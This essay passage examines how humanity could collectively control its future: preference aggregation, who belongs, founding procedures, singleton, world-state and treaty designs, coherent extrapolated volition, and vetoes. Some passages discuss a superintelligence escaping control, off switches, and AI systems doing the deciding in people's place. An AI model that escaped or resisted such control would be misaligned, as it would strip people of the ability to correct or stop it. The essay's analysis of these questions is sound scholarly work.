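The three should halt development if φ adds up the scores, slow down if it prioritizes whoever would be worst off, and speed up if it follows the majority. Adding the scores assumes that a ten from Amara means the same as a ten from Bruno. If Amara were more reserved and gave every option half as many points, halting would fall from first place to last, even though she wanted it just as much.

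Konya and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a single decision requires such a function, but they take no firm position on which one is right. Their argument depends on the choice, because they want humanity to choose its own future, and in the example whoever picks φ also picks the future. All three people could be asked which φ they prefer, but combining their answers would require another rule.

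Riker thought that the people often have no will, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Konya and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the will of humanity as a set of individual preferences, which exists however much people disagree. They consider requiring this will to be coherent or to come from collective discussion, but decline because they do not want to exclude any part of what people want. As a result, the will they define cannot guide action on any question that divides people. Even if every row of the matrix were identical, Collins would say that eight billion people had each made the same decision separately, without humanity making it as a group.

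The matrix would be most useful where people agree. Nearly everyone's will presumably fits the item "humans don't all die next year", and any reasonable φ would reflect that. An AI system that reliably avoided futures almost everyone rejects would be much safer, but it would still have to choose among the many remaining futures.

It would also have to rely on software to predict nearly all of the matrix. In an example from Konya and colleagues, everyone alive contributes one item and spends every second of a year judging items, at ten seconds each. Together they would complete only 0.04 per cent of the matrix, so the designers would have to decide which items to ask about.

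This weakens an otherwise attractive part of the proposal. Konya and colleagues hold that people reveal their will only through deliberate, voluntary actions whose effects on the future everyone understands, as in an election. Someone who votes this way helps cause the result, as Lovett and Zuehl require of an author, but someone whose preferences are predicted by a computer does not, even if the prediction is correct.

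The same problem affects how Konya and colleagues measure power. They estimate that humanity uses about 20 terawatts, roughly 5 of them in ways that accord with human will. If a dictator happened to build the railways and hospitals that people wanted, the second figure would rise, even though nobody else could have made the dictator build anything different.

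## Decision procedures that collective human control would need

A formula for combining preferences, such as Konya and colleagues' φ, would be only one part of a procedure by which humanity could control its future. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences count, carry out the result and notice if it went wrong. Chin and colleagues' four requirements for control imply that such a procedure needs at least six parts, and a small group needs them as much as humanity does. Suppose that thirty households in an apartment building share an old boiler.

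### Six parts of a procedure

The building needs a rule for who is a member. If owners and tenants each think the decision is theirs, they may hire two different plumbers, and neither choice will count as the building's. Even a simple rule, such as one vote per occupied flat, prevents this, whether or not it is fair.

Members also need a way to put questions on the agenda. Otherwise whoever calls the meetings can keep the boiler off it for years without losing a vote. In the building, letting any three households demand a vote may be enough. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens, a little under 2 per cent of the electorate, can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. The same share of the world's adults would be about 100 million people, so a worldwide version would probably favour causes with rich organisers.

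Suppose the households vote to replace the boiler, but also vote against raising the monthly charge and against borrowing. Each vote may reflect what a majority wants, but nobody can act on all three. The households therefore need a rule that yields consistent decisions. They could agree that a vote to buy something also raises the charge to pay for it. This would make the group's decisions less responsive to its members' views on one question. The theorems on judgment aggregation show that this kind of loss is hard to avoid.

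After the vote, someone has to buy the boiler, or the vote will achieve as little as the pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. The households can appoint a treasurer who hires the plumber and can sue anyone who refuses to pay. They should also be able to dismiss the treasurer, because the treasurer's aims may differ from theirs.

They could detect failure by putting a thermometer in the top flat and having someone other than the plumber read it. Checks can fail even when many people take part. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly produced. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but that some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

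Finally, the households must be able to revise both their goals and their procedure. After several hot summers they may care more about cooling than heating, and large families may resent having one vote per flat. The households might require two-thirds support at two meetings held six months apart to change the rules, because a unanimity requirement would let one household block every change, and a bare majority at a single meeting would let a temporary majority make itself permanent.

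In a real block of flats, property law determines who the owners are, and the developer has often written the first rules before anyone moves in. Humanity has no outside party to settle these matters, so it would have to decide for itself who belongs and how to begin.

### Who decides who belongs

A group cannot decide who may vote just by holding a vote, because it would first need to know who may vote on that question. Political theorists have looked for a principle that could decide the question instead.

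Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This would give a translator in Lagos a say in whether an American company releases the model that costs her a job. But the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle is circular if it covers only the people affected by the decision actually made. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who takes part. For example, an American board might never consider a policy that a board with Nigerian members would adopt. Goodin concluded that the group should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

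Others would include only the people who are subject to the rules. This seems to fit existing states better, since people in France must obey French law and people in Peru mostly need not. However, Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state's border controls also coerce foreigners, who should therefore have a say in them. Similarly, the coalition that Barnett and Abeyta propose would threaten outsiders with sanctions and perhaps attacks, so by this principle it should let them help make its rules.

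If a rule bound the whole world, both principles would include every living adult, but neither would settle what to do about people who cannot take part. Nearly a third of people are under 18. Children make up more than half the population of Niger and about a seventh of Japan's, so a vote limited to adults would give Japan much more weight for its size than Niger. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents could vote on their children's behalf. That would correct the imbalance between countries, but parents might still vote for debts their children will have to repay.

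Future people are harder to include. They can't vote or authorise a representative, and today's decisions will partly determine which of them ever exist. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. A commissioner with a veto could protect future people better, but would hold power in their name without their authorisation. If proxies cast votes for future people in proportion to their likely numbers, they could outvote everyone alive.

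*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a provisional answer to the question of whose wishes should count. It describes what a superintelligence should aim for if its builders did not want to impose their own values. The superintelligence would start from the wishes of everyone alive today and let them decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees, so the builders would not need to know the right membership in advance. But Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of humanity might use this power to exclude the other 20 per cent.

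Swiss history shows that an electorate that starts with the wrong members can correct its own membership, but the people it excludes have to wait for the members to change their minds. About two-thirds of the men who voted in a 1959 national referendum refused to give women the vote, and about two-thirds agreed to it in 1971. A worldwide procedure could reduce the danger of starting with the wrong members through a founding rule that lets members admit people but never expel them. Future people would then become members as they were born or came of age, provided that earlier generations had left them decisions to make.

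### How a group without a procedure adopts one

Even if everyone agreed on who belongs to the group, they would still need to adopt a decision procedure, and a group normally adopts one by following a procedure it already has. Townsend raises this puzzle against Pettit's account, in which people become a group agent by responding to contradictions among their majority votes.

A television station might ask three viewers whether it should replace one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Two of the three might want the diving, but two might also want to keep the first programme, and two the second. These majorities conflict, but the viewers have no reason to resolve the conflict because they were not trying to decide anything together. A court whose judges voted in the same pattern would have to reconcile the results before issuing a verdict. Humanity is currently more like the viewers. If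 polls showed that most people wanted faster medical progress but opposed the research it required, nobody would have to choose between these views on humanity's behalf.

Pettit can explain why the judges feel this pressure without assuming the court is already an agent. Each judge can intend that they serve a purpose together, just as neighbours can intend to push a car together. They can then act jointly to set up a procedure. Townsend accepts this explanation but doubts Pettit's account of how people respond to the pressure. If the judges adopt a fixed order for their questions, they first have to choose that order, and the choice may depend on further questions. Pettit prefers straw votes, in which members vote provisionally, look for contradictions and choose which judgment to revise. But Townsend thinks a group that does this is already reasoning as one agent, so straw votes can't explain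 how it became one.

This doesn't stop people from founding a chess club. Someone suggests a meeting, someone chairs it, and the others go along because they want to play chess. The club didn't decide any of this, since it didn't exist yet. The method is harmless largely because anyone who dislikes whoever is chairing can stay at home. People would not have that option if the club included everyone and could enforce its rules.

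In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt finds a similar problem in Hobbes. Wendt explains that Hobbes gives people a good reason to obey a state that already exists, but does not show how they could create one. Without a state, they cannot trust each other to keep the agreement to form it. The soldiers and police who enforce the agreement would also need protection from one another, and no higher power exists to provide it.

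Townsend tentatively suggests that groups become agents partly because others recognise them. A chess player cannot become good just by deciding that she is, and has to earn the respect of players she considers good. Similarly, the members of a group could ask a wider community to treat them as one agent, but humanity has no wider community to ask. Wendt proposes that a world state could gain recognition from its own members and define itself against its violent past instead of against foreigners. This may explain how a world state could last, but it explains less well how one could start, because its members would have to accept it before it existed.

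Chapman, in *Shared Agency and the Ethics of Democracy*, discusses a form of the puzzle called the paradox of constitutionalism. A people should be able to change the institutions that organise it, but can act as a people only through those institutions. Chapman uses Bratman's theory to argue that citizens should treat existing institutions as shared plans. Plans are meant to settle what to do, so a plan can guide people even if it isn't the best one. For example, even if elections would work better with voters wearing red or blue hats for a satellite to count, wearing a blue hat on election day achieves nothing unless other people share the plan.

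People can revise a plan while following it. If two people are painting a house and their chosen colour goes out of stock, they can ask whether the colour or the timetable matters more to what they agreed, without starting again. Similarly, humanity could begin with the institutions it has, including states, treaties and the United Nations, and adapt them one at a time.

However, Chapman thinks a plan for democracy deserves this respect only if it achieves a plausible form of democracy. The UN General Assembly, where dictators' envoys vote, would struggle to meet that condition. Chapman also concedes that even a modern state cannot fully meet the conditions for shared intention.

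Reformers may also have to break the old rules to replace them. The first constitution of the United States required all thirteen states to agree to any change. The men who drafted its replacement in 1787 required only nine states to ratify it, and it would take effect only among those that did. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, joined only in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. The new procedure gained acceptance because some states went ahead and the others eventually found it better to join. If a worldwide procedure began this way, its founders would have most of the control at the start, and the rest of humanity would depend on them to share it.

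### Designs for deciding as a species

Nick Bostrom's singleton is the most general of the proposed designs. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a world where everyone held the same values, or followed a moral code that rewarded those who kept it. The EA Forum's entry on singletons explains that humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent. By Collins's account of group decisions, shared values alone would not be enough to make humanity behave that way.

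A singleton could prevent arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. Bostrom also gives the best objection to it, which is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does. A badly governed state may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them, or learn from their success, but a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain many different societies within itself. That would help only as long as the singleton stayed good, because it could abolish those societies if it went bad.

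Wendt's proposal for a world state is more definite. It would be a state in the full sense, with a monopoly on organised force, legitimacy, sovereignty and the ability to act as one agent. Countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, and the world state would not need a single leader. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that world government was returning to mainstream scholarship, in forms ranging from a formal state to much looser systems.

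Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years. His reasons are that weapons keep making war more destructive and that people keep demanding recognition as equals, which sovereign states can always withdraw from foreigners. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 now. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that almost nothing except death is beyond the power of human free will. P2P Foundation's *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It* predicts that the stable result will be a global governance network rather than a world state.

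Kant feared that a world state would be despotic. Wendt answers that sovereign states can already kill foreigners without being accountable to them, so a system of sovereign states is despotic too. This is a fair reply for people whom foreign armies attack, but it is less reassuring for people who now hope to escape their own government by moving abroad.

A network of treaties would require less of states than a world state would. Wendt objects that a state could withdraw and rearm. More importantly, in his view, each state would keep the right to stop treating foreigners as equals, so their recognition as equals would never be secure. Defenders can reply that treaties can make leaving expensive, as the ozone treaty did, and that the other treaties can survive if one fails. But a network has no general way to settle conflicts between treaties, since even the International Court of Justice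 can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord would postpone the largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then begin a "long reflection", taking as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that this will happen but treats it as an ideal to approximate. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping everyone from doing anything irreversible would require a powerful world authority, which might never give up its power. MacAskill accepts that people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep other choices open. The long reflection would therefore require a good deal of collective control before it could begin.

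Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a superintelligence work out what everyone would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would not simply hand him box A. The AI would act where people's predicted wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also work out what procedure people would want in its place, and could replace itself with that.

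When critics worried about the mistreatment of minorities, Yudkowsky replied that programmers who wrote a bill of rights into the system would be taking over the world. They could at most appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. The predicted wishes also may no longer be people's own. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about an abstract simulation. If the AI modeled the hunter-gatherer with all the scientist's knowledge, it might replace his wishes instead of discovering them.

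In the mailing-list message *Re: Collective Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky wrote that the collective volition itself acts, and that the AI is a process that defines itself as an approximation to it. But people whose wishes the AI predicted would not have jointly decided what it did. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people know enough to vote for what they really want, which partly answers this objection.

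An AI could instead combine the preferences people already have. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn from human behaviour. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 suggests how such a machine might serve many people. Suppose that everyone, including the machine, has consistent preferences about risky choices and agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the machine is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Its preferences must then take the form

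*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

up to a constant, where *u*ᵢ measures how much person *i* wants an outcome and *a*ᵢ is that person's weight. The theorem does not determine the weights, so whoever sets them decides how much each person counts. Russell's reply to worries about control is that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. That works well for one owner. If half of humanity wanted the machine off and half wanted it on, it would still need a rule for whom to obey.

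| Design | Members | Agenda | Consistent decisions | Carrying them out | Detecting failure | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Left open | Left open | Yes, roughly, by definition | Yes | No neighbours for comparison | Possible, but it could become permanent |
| World state | All individuals and states | Left open | Yes, on the use of force | Yes, perhaps through national armies | Left open | Yes, but no right to secede |
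| Treaty network | States that join | Governments | Within treaties, not between them | Governments | Good in some treaties | Often only with each state's consent |
| Long reflection | Everyone, over generations | Open debate | Left open | Needs an authority to prevent irreversible acts | Debate | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive at the start | The AI | Where predicted wishes agree | The AI | The AI, perhaps with a Last Judge | The AI, following predicted wishes |
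| AI that combines preferences | Designers choose | The AI | Yes, once someone sets the weights | The AI | The AI, from people's behaviour | People, if they agree and the AI lets them |

The designs that rely on AI address most of the requirements in the table, but mostly by having the AI do what people would have to do themselves to be in control. Under treaties, humans do this work, though few people outside governments take part. A democratic world state could in principle meet every requirement, but Wendt leaves several of the most important details open, and nobody has found a safe way to start one.

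### The case for many centres

Some people would prefer that nobody meet the whole specification. They think a single agent that can act for humanity can also ruin it, and that safety comes from having many independent centres of power. Chin and colleagues defend part of this view, though they also believe humanity can hold control. They argue that civilisation has been resilient because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons, much as a varied ecosystem can survive the loss of one species.

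They worry that AI is reducing this variety. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88 per cent of the market for connecting business software to language models. If these models share blind spots, organisations that once made different mistakes will start to make the same ones. Chin and colleagues suggest borrowing from bank regulation, which imposes stricter requirements on banks as they become more important to the financial system. Regulators keep the strictest category empty to discourage any bank from growing into it.

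Whether many centres are safer than one depends on how many failures humanity can survive and whether the centres fail independently. Suppose each centre has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly, independently of the others. If humanity survives as long as one centre stays sound, having ten centres instead of one reduces the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to one in ten billion. If a single failure is enough to ruin everyone, having ten raises the chance to about 65 per cent. If all ten rely on the same AI model and fail together, the chance stays at 10 per cent under either assumption.

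Bad government mostly fits the favourable case, because people can flee a tyranny or help overthrow it if freer countries exist. A superintelligence that escaped control might fit the unfavourable one. Advocates of many centres can answer that other AI systems would contain the one that escaped. That depends on whether defending against such a system is easier than attacking with one, which nobody knows. Advocates can also point out that a world body strong enough to stop every dangerous project might be the failure that ruins everyone.

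The two views are easier to reconcile if the world body has very limited powers. It could govern only the few dangers where a single failure could affect everyone, and leave the rest to states, towns and individuals. The building's households share decisions about the boiler without voting on one another's furniture. But someone has to decide which dangers qualify, and a body that could decide this alone could extend its own powers.

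### Whether a veto would be enough

One way to limit such a body would be to give it only a veto, so that it could stop things but not choose what happens instead. Yudkowsky applies this idea to the programmers of a superintelligence: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In Chin and colleagues' terms, people who can reliably stop something control whether they achieve the goal of preventing it. If what most people want is for nobody to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, a veto might give them much of the control they care about.

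A veto can protect people only when doing nothing is safe. It can stop the release of a dangerous model, but it can also block a treaty against such models and let the race to build them continue. A veto is also no use against an asteroid or a natural pandemic, where somebody has to act.

Who holds the veto also matters. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations could block a proposal, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, only about 14 per cent of proposals would pass. If blocking a proposal instead took a majority of humanity, humanity would again need rules on membership, voting and enforcement. This would still be easier than governing the world, because people would vote on single yes-or-no questions, where majority voting does not risk contradiction.

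People may also veto changes they would later welcome. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should be able to veto the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some opponents of slavery might have reconsidered abolition if they had known it would lead to interracial marriage. A veto that only delayed a change would let later generations reconsider, but the delay could harm people who needed the change.

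People who can reverse a decision avoid some of these problems, because they can try something before they judge it. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, which it said did the work of 700 people. According to Chin and colleagues, the quality of service then fell, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna committed to hiring staff again. It could do this because there were still people who knew how to do the job.

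That may not remain true after a longer handover. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then unexpectedly lost access to it. In the fractions task, they then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. If AI systems governed for a generation, people might keep the legal right to take back control but lose the skills and institutions they needed to use it. To keep the right usable, governments would have to keep training people for the work and regularly have them take over from the AI for a time.
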